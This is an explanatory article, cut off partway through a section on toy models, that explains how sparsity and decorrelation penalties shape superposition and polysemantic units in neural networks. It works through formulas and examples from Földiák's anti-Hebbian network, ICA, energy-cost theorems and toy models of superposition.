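# How sparsity and decorrelation penalties affect the interpretability and editing of neural networks

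## Hidden units, concepts and the penalties placed on them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Few of those numbers mean anything obvious to a person. Since at least 1990, researchers have tried to change this by adding penalties during training. Sparsity penalties discourage the network from having many numbers active at once or many connections between them, and decorrelation penalties discourage several numbers from rising and falling together. Researchers hope that each recognisable property of the input will then correspond to its own number, which people can read and change without disturbing the rest. In image classifiers, decorrelation penalties were originally meant to reduce overfitting (memorising the training examples).

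### Units, activations and the loss

Each intermediate number is a hidden unit, and its value on a given input is its activation. A unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by a list of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function φ, so its activation is a = φ(w · z), where z is the incoming vector and w is the list of weights. One common φ, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The activation then multiplies a second list of weights, and the product goes on to later layers. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) calls the two lists the unit's read row and write column. Understanding what a unit does requires both, because the read row determines which inputs activate it and the write column determines what it then contributes to later layers.

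Training adjusts the weights to lower a single number, the loss. For a language model the task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The training procedure works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the helpful direction, and repeats. A penalty enters by simple addition:

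total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The factor λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task error. When λ is zero, the network trains as usual, and larger values allow more error on the task in exchange for a smaller penalty. Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because the penalty is summed over all units and inputs in some papers and averaged in others.

Most of the recent networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector, h, in two steps, first computing h′ = h + attention(h) and then h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′). The final vector is therefore the starting one plus everything the layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that much of the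 analysis of these models depends on this property. Attention carries information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads, each with a pattern, which determines the positions it draws from, and a value, which determines what it moves from there. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) notes that anyone can plot and read the pattern, while the value is opaque. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It is a bank of hidden units of the kind just described, also called neurons, with 3,072 per layer in the small GPT-2 design. The model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

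### When one unit carries several concepts

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) use "concept" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. Barez and colleagues use the word more widely, for any reusable piece of information in the network, whether or not people have a name for it. The narrower sense suits someone who wants to interpret a network, but under it a unit that responds to exactly one thing may seem to respond to a mixture of things, because nobody has a word for that one thing.

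Many hidden units respond to inputs that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such a unit is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

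One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations may be negative. It can store three of those properties as vectors 120 degrees apart: Korean text as (1, 0), HTTP requests as (−0.5, 0.87) and citations as (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's vector. On Korean text, this gives 1 for Korean and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only Korean remains. If a text contains both Korean and an HTTP request, the dot product for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and most features of text are rare.

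This arrangement makes the units harder to interpret from outside. The first unit responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 could mean that the text is either a request or a citation. Editing one feature also affects the others. Setting the first unit to zero to delete "Korean" changes the arrow for HTTP requests to (0, 0.87), so the check for requests returns 0.75 instead of 1. The edit unintentionally weakens citations by a quarter as well.

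Researchers disagree about how much of the mixing in real networks comes from superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the most famous polysemantic neurons in image models to ordinary architectural flaws. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their finding does not rule out a neuron that contributes one concept on one input and an unrelated one on another.

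### The penalties as formulas

The most common penalty on activations is the L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values over all units and inputs:

P = Σ |aᵢ|

The L1 penalty has a constant slope, so lowering an activation from 0.1 to 0 reduces the penalty as much as lowering another from 0.9 to 0.8. This pushes small activations all the way to zero. If the penalty used squares instead of absolute values, the first change would reduce it by 0.01 and the second by 0.17, and small activations would stay above zero. A network canReduce the L1 penalty without becoming sparser by halving a unit's activation and doubling its write column, which halves the unit's penalty and leaves the output unchanged. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), the penalty remains effective because every activation lies between 0 and 1, so the network cannot simply avoid it by rescaling.

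The top-k rule does without a penalty and imposes sparsity directly. In each layer, on each input, only the k largest values survive:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ is among the k largest values in the layer, and 0 otherwise

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 2, the values 3, 1, 0.5 and 2 become 3, 0, 0 and 2. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, keep 64 values out of 1,024 or 2,048. The rule fixes how many units are active on each input, but not which ones. With an L1 penalty, the number of active units can differ from one input to the next.

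Weight sparsity concerns the connections. The usual form is a limit:

minimise the task loss subject to ‖W‖₀ ≤ K

Here ‖W‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights. A network with ten million weights and K = 10,000 keeps one connection in a thousand. Gradient descent cannot reduce this count directly, because a small change to a nonzero weight does not change the count. A common remedy is to take an ordinary training step and then set all but the K largest weights in magnitude to zero. The limit does not restrict activations, so a unit with three incoming connections may be active on every input.

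All of these costs can be worked out unit by unit or weight by weight. A decorrelation penalty looks at pairs of units. For a layer with C units, Oskin uses the mean squared off-diagonal entry of the correlation matrix:

P = (1 / C(C − 1)) × Σ Rᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j, where Rᵢⱼ = cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) / √(var(aᵢ) var(aⱼ))

Four inputs and three units are enough to see it work.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
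|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Units A and B are active together on half the inputs, and their averages are 0.5 and 0.75, so their covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.1875, which makes the correlation 0.58. Unit C is active on one of the two inputs where A is on and on one of the two where A is off, and its correlation with A is zero. With B it comes to −0.58. The whole matrix is:

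| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| B | 0.58 | 1 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 1 |

The penalty leaves out the diagonal because every unit correlates perfectly with itself. Four of the six remaining entries have a square of 0.33 and the other two are zero, so the penalty is 1.33 / 6, or about 0.22. Because the correlations are squared, B and C, which tend to be active at different times, add as much to the penalty as A and B, which tend to be active together. Rescaling a unit's activations, for example by doubling them all, doesn't lower the penalty because the correlations stay the same. In practice, the training procedure re-estimates the matrix from each batch of text.

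### Three quantities that resemble one another

Correlation between units compares the columns of the activation table, while similarity between inputs compares its rows, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Inputs 1 and 4 have a cosine of 0 because no unit is active on both. Adding 10 to every number in the table leaves the correlations between units unchanged but raises the cosine between inputs 1 and 4 to 0.996. A network can therefore have uncorrelated units even when the cosine between its inputs is close to 1, so a drop in the similarity between inputs is weak evidence that the units have become less correlated.

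Overlap between weight vectors is usually measured as Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over pairs of different vectors, which can be computed without the table or running the network. It is tied to correlation only under strong assumptions. If the layer has no φ, the covariance of two units is wᵢᵀSwⱼ, where S is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. When those inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, S is a multiple of the identity, so the covariance is proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ. Real inputs do not meet these conditions. For example, one unit might take input only from a signal for "begins with a question word" and another only from a signal for "ends with a question mark". Their weight vectors need not overlap, yet the two units will be active on largely the same sentences.

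All three quantities appear in the paper by Yan and colleagues, who fine-tune language models on human preferences. They first show that the overlap of weight vectors matches the correlation of activations in a linear model with independent inputs. They measure decorrelation as one minus the cosine similarity between activations from different inputs. Their training penalty, with λ = 0.0001, is ‖zzᵀ − I‖², the squared distance between what they call the feature correlation matrix and the identity. This matrix compares either units or inputs, depending on which the rows of z represent.

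### Measuring what a penalty does

Selectivity is the hardest outcome to pin down. Takahashi and colleagues add up a unit's activation over every occurrence of each token, convert the totals into shares p that sum to one, and compute the entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

A unit active on a single token has an entropy of 0. One that spreads its activation evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6, and the maximum for the paper's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is 10.4. Low entropy means that a unit is active on few tokens, but those tokens may not share a concept. A unit active only on "Korean" and "HTTP" would have a lower entropy than a unit active on fifty comparative adjectives, although the adjectives are closer in meaning. The same paper adds a second entropy that takes into account how similar in meaning the tokens are.

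When the experimenter has built the data and knows every feature in it, monosemanticity can be measured more directly. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a unit's strongest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all of them, and counts the unit as monosemantic if the result is above 0.999. Nobody has a complete list of features for natural text. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write that monosemanticity has no agreed operational definition and treat their own measures as proxies. Part of the difficulty is that the number of meanings a unit has depends on how finely the list divides features. A unit active on "longer" and "less" has two meanings if the list has an entry for each word, but one if it has a single entry for comparatives.

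Task performance is easier to measure. The standard measure for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average task loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For image classifiers and question-answering tests, the usual measure is accuracy. These figures belong beside any claim about readable units, because a damaged network can be easier to read. Oskin found this by accident after training eight transformers with the same recipe and different random starts. Five reached perplexities of 19.0 to 19.7, and three failed, at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. On a measure of how well a unit's weights reveal the inputs that drive it, the failed models scored 41 to 49 and the others scored 34 to 38.

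To judge an edit, one compares the model's predictions before and after it on text that the edit should have left alone. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old probabilities P and the new ones Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log (P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the edit changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.027. A weak edit does little harm anywhere, so Oskin first scales the edits until they all promote their targets equally, then compares the off-target divergence at positions where the edited unit is inactive. This can miss some damage. If a unit is active on both Korean text and HTTP requests, an edit meant for Korean will also disturb the requests, but that damage isn't counted because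 the unit is active there. Measuring wherever the concept is absent would catch it, but would require labeling the concept.

In this field, an explanation of a prediction is usually a list of the components behind it. Direct logit attribution produces this list by splitting the logit of the predicted token into the amount each component contributed, which is possible because every component adds to the residual stream. The length of the explanation is the number of components needed to reach, say, 90% of the total. Contributions can be positive or negative, so this length depends heavily on how the total is defined. Suppose the contributions are +6, +3, +1, −4 and −4. Their sum is 2, and the first component alone exceeds 90% of it. If only positive contributions count, the total is 10 and two components are needed. If absolute values count, the total is 18 and four are needed. In a 12-layer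 transformer, Oskin got medians of 53, 11,974 and 23,971 components for the same predictions under these three conventions. Two papers may therefore report very different explanation lengths only because they define the total differently.

A short list of components is of little use if the network does not depend on them. Two experiments test whether such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network really does. The first, ablation, removes the listed components and checks whether the prediction changes, which would show that they are necessary. The second keeps them, sets everything else at that position to zero, and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which would show that they are sufficient. In Oskin's transformer, removing a median of 13 components changed the prediction, and a search found sufficient sets with a median of 8 components. Sets of 8 components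 drawn at random never reproduced the prediction in 115 cases. Adding up contributions cannot replace either experiment. When Oskin removed components, the logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components then computed something different. Sufficient sets are also not unique. Searches from different starting points often found different sets for the same prediction, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common.

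## Why uncorrelated units can still mix concepts, and what sparsity adds

Peter Földiák's *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning* (1990) describes one of the earliest networks to combine decorrelation with sparsity. The network is a single layer of units that learns to code images without labels. Inhibitory connections between the units decorrelate them, and an adjustable threshold keeps each unit active on only a small share of the images.

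### Földiák's network

Unit i receives pixel j through a weight qᵢⱼ and the activation of every other unit through a lateral weight wᵢⱼ. The lateral weights are zero or negative, so an active unit can only suppress the others. For each image, the activations settle at values that satisfy

yᵢ = f(Σ qᵢⱼxⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼyⱼ − tᵢ)

where f is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1 and tᵢ is the unit's threshold. The network rounds the results to 0 or 1 and then adjusts itself by three rules:

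Δqᵢⱼ = β yᵢ (xⱼ − qᵢⱼ)

Δwᵢⱼ = −α (yᵢyⱼ − p²)

Δtᵢ = γ (yᵢ − p)

Here α, β and γ are small step sizes, and p is the share of images on which each unit should be active.

The rule for q is Hebbian, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. It changes a unit's weights only when the unit is active, and moves them toward the current image. The weights therefore approach the average of the images that activate the unit, and can be plotted as a picture. The rule for w is anti-Hebbian. The inhibition between two units grows each time they are active together and slowly fades otherwise. It stops changing on average when they are active together on a share p² of the images. The rule for t raises a unit's threshold if the unit is active too often and lowers it if the unit is active too rarely, until the unit is active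 on a share p of the images.

When both of these targets hold, the covariance of two units is p² − p × p = 0. The network still tolerates negative correlations. The lateral weights cannot become positive, so nothing pushes two units that are active at different times to become active together. Oskin's penalty, by contrast, counts negative correlations as heavily as positive ones.

Földiák first tested the network on images of bars. *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2009), a set of University of Miyazaki lecture notes on the paper, describes the experiment. Each image had 8 × 8 pixels, and each of 16 possible lines, eight horizontal and eight vertical, appeared in it independently with probability 1/8. By step 1,200, each of the layer's 16 units responded to one line, so an average image, which contained two lines, activated two units.

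The threshold rule helps explain why no unit settled on two lines. If the target activity p is 1/8, the frequency of each line, a unit for one line meets the target exactly. A unit that responded to either of two lines would be active on 15/64 of the images, almost twice the target, so its threshold would rise. The setting was favourable, though, because the lines were independent and equally common, and the layer had exactly one unit for each.

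A second experiment removed that last advantage. The network again had 16 units, but the inputs were 82 characters from a computer font, appearing as often as they do in English text. The characters ended up sharing 48 codes with zero to four active units each, and k, B, R and F all activated the same two units. Anyone labelling units by character would call those two polysemantic. The units also remained somewhat dependent on one another. If they were independent, their entropies would add up to the entropy of the whole code, but the sum was 5.86 bits and the code carried 4.22. For the pixels, the figures were 24.14 and 4.34 bits, so the network had removed most of the redundancy without giving each character its own unit.

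*Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (2025) reproduced Földiák's result with bars, and Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a series of later sparse coding networks back to Földiák, all of which use lateral inhibition to decorrelate their units. Földiák's rules are local and have no overall loss to minimise, but *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network for Online Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2015) derives both Hebbian and anti-Hebbian rules from a single cost, which measures how much the similarities between the network's outputs differ from those between its inputs.

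### A rotation that leaves the correlation at zero

Decorrelation alone would not have been enough to separate the lines. Take two independent yes-or-no concepts, s₁ and s₂, each present with probability p. One network gives each concept its own unit. Another has a unit for the sum, (s₁ + s₂)/√2, and a unit for the difference, (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Geometrically, the second code is the first one turned by 45 degrees, apart from a change of sign. The covariance of its two units is

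½ (var(s₁) − var(s₂)) = 0

because the concepts have the same variance. Both codes therefore have a decorrelation penalty of zero, although each unit in the second responds to both concepts. The task loss may not distinguish them either, since a later layer can recover s₁ and s₂ by adding and subtracting the two units.

But editing a mixed unit disturbs both concepts, as it does with superposition. On an input that contains only the first concept, setting the sum unit to zero changes the recovered values from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and −0.5.

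An L1 penalty can tell the two codes apart:

| Concepts present | Probability at p = 0.1 | Sum unit | Difference unit | L1 cost of separate units | L1 cost of mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Second only | 0.09 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

The mean penalty is 2p for separate units and 2p(2 − p)/√2 for mixed ones. At p = 0.1 these are 0.20 and 0.27, so the penalty favours one concept per unit. Separate units have a lower penalty when one concept occurs alone but a higher one when both occur together, so the mixed code has the lower mean once the concepts are common enough, at p above 2 − √2, or about 0.59. No rotation between 0 and 45 degrees gives a lower mean penalty than the better of these two codes.

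The L1 penalty therefore separates concepts that are usually absent. But many properties, such as brightness or position, are always present and vary by degree. For two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean L1 penalty is 1.00 for separate units and 0.94 for mixed units, so the penalty favors mixing. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, explain this geometrically. Activations with equal L1 penalty lie on a diamond, while evenly spread factors fill a square, and the square fits the diamond best when turned by 45 degrees, which mixes the factors. They trained networks on six such factors with sparsity penalties of various strengths, and none separated the factors. A sparsity penalty on the weights did not help either. When they replaced the factors with six categories, only one of which was present at a time, the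 L1 penalty gave each category its own units.

The same ambiguity arises in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering signals from mixtures of them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. Many ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means transforming it so that its variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance matrix is then the identity, I. Applying any rotation Q changes it to

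Q I Qᵀ = I

so the covariances contain no information about which rotation would recover the original signals. ICA finds the rotation from other statistics. In the example above, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because the difference is always 0 when the sum is 1.41. A method that looks for independent variables can use this, while a penalty on correlations cannot detect it.

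Even full independence does not determine the rotation when the signals are Gaussian, because independent Gaussian variables of equal variance remain independent under any rotation. Most ICA algorithms therefore look for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian. Sparse signals are zero most of the time and occasionally large, which makes them far from Gaussian and well suited to these algorithms. The network in *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network for Online Sparse Dictionary Learning* can also find independent components in data that has already been whitened. All of this assumes that the observed data are a linear mixture of the signals. Whittington and colleagues note that for nonlinear mixtures, independence is provably too weak to identify the signals.

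### Concepts that tend to occur together

When concepts are independent, a decorrelation penalty is the same for separate and mixed units. Real concepts are often correlated, and mixing them then lowers the penalty. Suppose s₁ and s₂ still have equal variance but now have a correlation of 0.5. With one unit per concept, the units have the same correlation as the concepts, and Oskin's formula gives a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25. If the units instead represent the sum and the difference of s₁ and s₂, the penalty is zero. The sum and the difference remain uncorrelated because their covariance depends only on the difference between the two variances.

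A sparsity penalty may be too weak to stop a decorrelation penalty from mixing correlated concepts. If each concept is present on 10% of inputs, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are present on 5.5% and exactly one on 9%. The mean L1 penalty is 0.200 for separate units and 0.205 for mixed ones. Separating the concepts lowers the L1 penalty by only 0.005, while mixing them lowers the decorrelation penalty by 0.25. In a loss with both terms, the mixed code has the lower total once the λ for decorrelation exceeds about 2% of the λ for L1.

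The resulting units can still be meaningful. If one concept is "begins with a question word" and the other is "ends with a question mark", their sum is close to "is a question", which most people would recognise. Their difference, which is positive for one kind of incomplete question and negative for the other, is harder to name. Neither unit lets an editor change the question mark alone. How often this mixing happens has to be measured, but decorrelation raised polysemanticity in at least one trained language model, discussed below.

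### Nonnegative activations and an energy cost

Another way to rule out the rotation is to forbid negative activations, as a ReLU does, and penalize the square of each activation. Neuroscientists call the squared penalty energy, because neurons use more energy when they fire more. By itself, this penalty cannot distinguish between the two codes from the worked example, because rotation preserves squared length and both codes have a mean energy of 2p. But when activations cannot be negative, the network has to add a constant 0.71 to the difference unit, which would otherwise sometimes be −0.71. This raises the mean energy of the mixed code to 2p + 0.5, which is 0.70 at p = 0.1, compared with 0.20 for separate units. The gap is 0.5 at every p, so the energy penalty, unlike the L1 penalty, does not begin to favour the mixed code when the concepts become common.

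Whittington and colleagues state this as a theorem for k independent factors e₁ to eₖ, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The activations are a linear function of the factors, z = Me + b, and cannot be negative. Their variances must add up to a fixed number C, so the energy cannot be lowered by shrinking all the activations to zero. Under these conditions, each unit encodes at most one factor in every code with the lowest mean energy.

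The proof rests on the constant b. Since the factors are independent, they can all take their worst values at once, so unit j needs a constant of at least a Σₖ |Mⱼₖ| to stay nonnegative. A unit that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂, for instance, needs 1.4a, while a unit that computes e₁ has the same variance and needs only a. With the smallest permitted constants, the mean energy is

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

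The assumptions fix the first term. The second term is positive if any unit depends on two factors and zero otherwise, so the minimum requires one factor per unit.

The first theorem allows the network to drop factors, since a single unit carrying one factor can supply all the required variance. The second theorem rules this out. The network receives only mixtures of the factors, x = De, and must reconstruct x exactly from its activations through a linear read-out, x = Wz + c. If the columns of D are perpendicular and equally long, and the sum of the squared read-out weights is fixed, then the codes with the lowest energy represent every factor and have at most one factor per unit, though several units may still represent the same factor. The condition on D is less restrictive than it looks, because a random D approximately meets it when the observations have many more dimensions than there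 are factors.

The published version of the second theorem did not require z to be a linear function of the factors, and without that assumption it is false. Whittington and colleagues corrected it after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error. Their counterexample uses two independent factors spread evenly from −1 to 1. It takes the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, and splits each into a positive and a negative part, which gives four nonnegative units:

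max(u, 0), max(−u, 0), max(v, 0), max(−v, 0)

where u is the scaled sum and v the scaled difference. All four units mix the factors, yet the mean energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same read-out cost. Splitting e₁ and e₂ themselves in the same way also gives 2/3, so the energy cost is again indifferent to the rotation. This matters for practical networks, because a ReLU computes exactly this kind of positive part.

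For nonlinear networks, the evidence is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues added penalties on negative activations, squared activations and squared weights to the task loss. The weight penalty prevents the network from lowering the penalty on squared activations just by rescaling its activations and weights. In networks with one hidden layer and six independent factors, each unit represented a single factor only when all three penalties were applied. Networks with five hidden ReLU layers separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were a linear mixture of them. When the inputs were cubed, only the later layers separated the factors.

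### Which correlated factors get their own units

Independence is a strong assumption, and it turns out to be stronger than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive an exact condition that applies to any finite dataset. Their network is a linear autoencoder, which encodes the factors s in nonnegative activations and then reconstructs them perfectly. It has more units than factors and minimises the mean energy plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. The best code has at most one factor per unit if and only if every nonzero list of mixing weights w satisfies

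(min w · s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

The minima are over the dataset, and s̄ is s minus its average. The formula requires each factor's sign to be chosen so that its minimum is no further from its average than its maximum is.

The inequality compares a unit that mixes the factors in proportions w with a set of units that carry them separately. The left side contains the squared constant that keeps the mixed unit nonnegative and a correction for correlations. The right side contains the squared constants of the separate units. If any w violates the inequality, the network saves energy by mixing the factors in those proportions. λ does not appear in the inequality, so changing the strength of the weight penalty does not change whether mixing saves energy.

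A second version of the theorem states this as a geometric test. Let F be the matrix with the squared minima of the centred factors on its diagonal and the negatives of their covariances elsewhere. The equation yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually describes an ellipse. The best code separates the factors exactly when the convex hull of the centred data, the smallest convex shape that contains every point, encloses this ellipse. If F has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the curve extends to infinity and the best code must mix the factors.

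In particular, separation is always best when every combination of extreme values occurs in the data. The correlated pair above meets this condition because both concepts, neither, or either one alone can be present. Separate units are therefore optimal under the energy cost despite the correlation of 0.5, whereas a decorrelation penalty would discourage them.

The result is different when one concept implies another. Every comparative adjective is an adjective, so the combination "comparative but not an adjective" never occurs. Suppose 10% of words are adjectives and 3% are comparatives. For w = (1, −1), which stands for "adjective but not comparative", the left side of the inequality is −0.049 and the right side is 0.011. The condition fails, and the best code mixes the two concepts. This mixing is more mathematical than semantic, since a person can name the property "adjective that is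 not comparative". A network might well learn this property instead of the plain category, and someone looking for an "adjective" unit would then find one that is inactive on comparatives.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the condition by constructing datasets and finding the best code for each. The condition correctly predicted which codes would mix factors, while a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not. In one dataset, removing a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed.

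They also trained nonlinear networks, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, a ReLU network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When region and position were independent, separate hidden units represented them. Units increasingly mixed the two as combinations were removed from the corners of the range, such as the lowest region with the lowest position, but not as combinations were removed along the diagonal. Correlating region and position while keeping every combination possible caused less mixing than removing corner combinations, even at the same level of statistical dependence. An autoencoder trained on more realistic images showed the same pattern.

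Because the exact condition requires the network to reconstruct every input perfectly, even one example in a billion can supply a missing corner. Dorrell and colleagues show that a network allowed some reconstruction error ignores very improbable points, so for a language model, a combination probably matters only if it occurs often enough to affect the loss.

Correlated concepts can also make a well-separated unit look polysemantic. In another simulation, a network tracked the positions of three objects that tended to lie near one another, and each unit encoded the position of one object. An experimenter who knew about only two objects would find that units for the third responded to both known ones. The same could happen to anyone who tests a language model's units against an incomplete list of concepts.

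The exact condition holds only for networks with more units than factors, and the corrected theorem of Whittington and colleagues requires at least as many units as factors. Neither applies to a layer that stores more features than it has units. In such a layer, some features must share units if each feature is to be recoverable.

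## Toy networks whose features are known in advance

Researchers have mainly used toy networks, which are small networks trained on artificial data, to study how such a layer divides its units among features. The experimenter invents the features and decides how often each one occurs. After training, the experimenter can switch on one feature at a time and count how many features each unit responds to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that the true features of a real model are unknown.

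### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze n features through a layer of m units and then reconstruct them. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the vector that stores feature i, and the same matrix is also used for decoding. The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

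Without the ReLU, the loss comes down to two competing terms:

L ∼ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features. The second, called interference, is the sum of the squared overlaps between feature vectors and is zero only when they are all perpendicular. (Yan and colleagues later used this overlap to justify a decorrelation loss, discussed below.) A linear network does no better by storing more than m features, because the second term rises by at least as much as the first falls. The ReLU changes this balance because it removes the effect of negative overlaps when only one feature is present, as in the earlier example with Korean text.

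Elhage and colleagues show the effect of sparsity with five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five as a regular pentagon.

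Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the vectors have length one, each has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The squares of these dot products add up to 1.5 for each vector and 7.5 for all five. No other arrangement of five vectors of length one in a plane has a lower total, according to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. When one feature is present at full strength, the ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, but the outputs for the two neighbours are still 0.31. A negative bias can make those zero too. If every vector is about 20% longer and every bias is −0.45, the active feature's output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. However, the outputs for weak features are then too low, and a true value of 0.5 gives an output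 of 0.28. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained had slight negative biases and lengthened vectors.

Rarity matters because features interfere with one another only when they occur together. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, where one unit stores two independent yes-or-no features as +1 and −1. If each is present with probability p, a ReLU decoder is wrong only when both are present and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives an error of p, so sharing the unit is better whenever p is below 1/2. If the network instead outputs the missing feature's average, the error is p(1 − p) and the threshold drops to 1/3. At p = 0.01, dropping a feature produces about fifty times as much error as sharing the unit.

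None of this yet concerns individual units. The hidden layer in this network has no activation function, so rotating it changes nothing in the output, and no unit has a special claim to a feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five units, keeping the best of 1,000 runs at each setting. The number of features per unit again depended on how often the features occurred:

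| Share of inputs on which each feature is present | What the five units represented |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20 to 50% | Three features with a unit each, and three more sharing two units |
| 5 to 8% | Eight features, with every unit polysemantic |

This task gives the network no reason to use the hidden ReLU, but computing the absolute value of each feature requires one. In networks trained to do that, with 100 features and 40 units, every unit was monosemantic when features were present on 30% of inputs, and every unit was highly polysemantic at 0.1%. Between those frequencies, the most important features tended to keep their own units. Many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a unit most strongly would think it was monosemantic.

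Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. Elhage and colleagues also report that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations easily removes superposition from these networks but raises the loss. In effect, the network drops features below a certain importance.

### The same loss with different units

In these networks, units were scarce. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied what happens when there are enough to go round. They generated 512 features, each present on one input in 64, so that an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix P compressed the feature values f into 64 numbers, x = Pf, and the network computed

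h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

with 1,024 units in h in most experiments. The features were thus already in superposition when they reached the network, but the hidden layer had two units for every feature.

Jermyn and colleagues set three tasks, all with squared error as the loss. The feature decoder must recover f from Pf. The re-projector must turn Pf into Qf, where Q is a second random matrix. The absolute-value network receives P(f₁ − f₂), the compressed difference between two sets of features, and must return the absolute value of every entry of f₁ − f₂. They scored each unit with the ratio described earlier. The threshold of 0.999 is strict, so a unit that responds with 1 to one feature and 0.002 to another counts as polysemantic because its score is 0.998.

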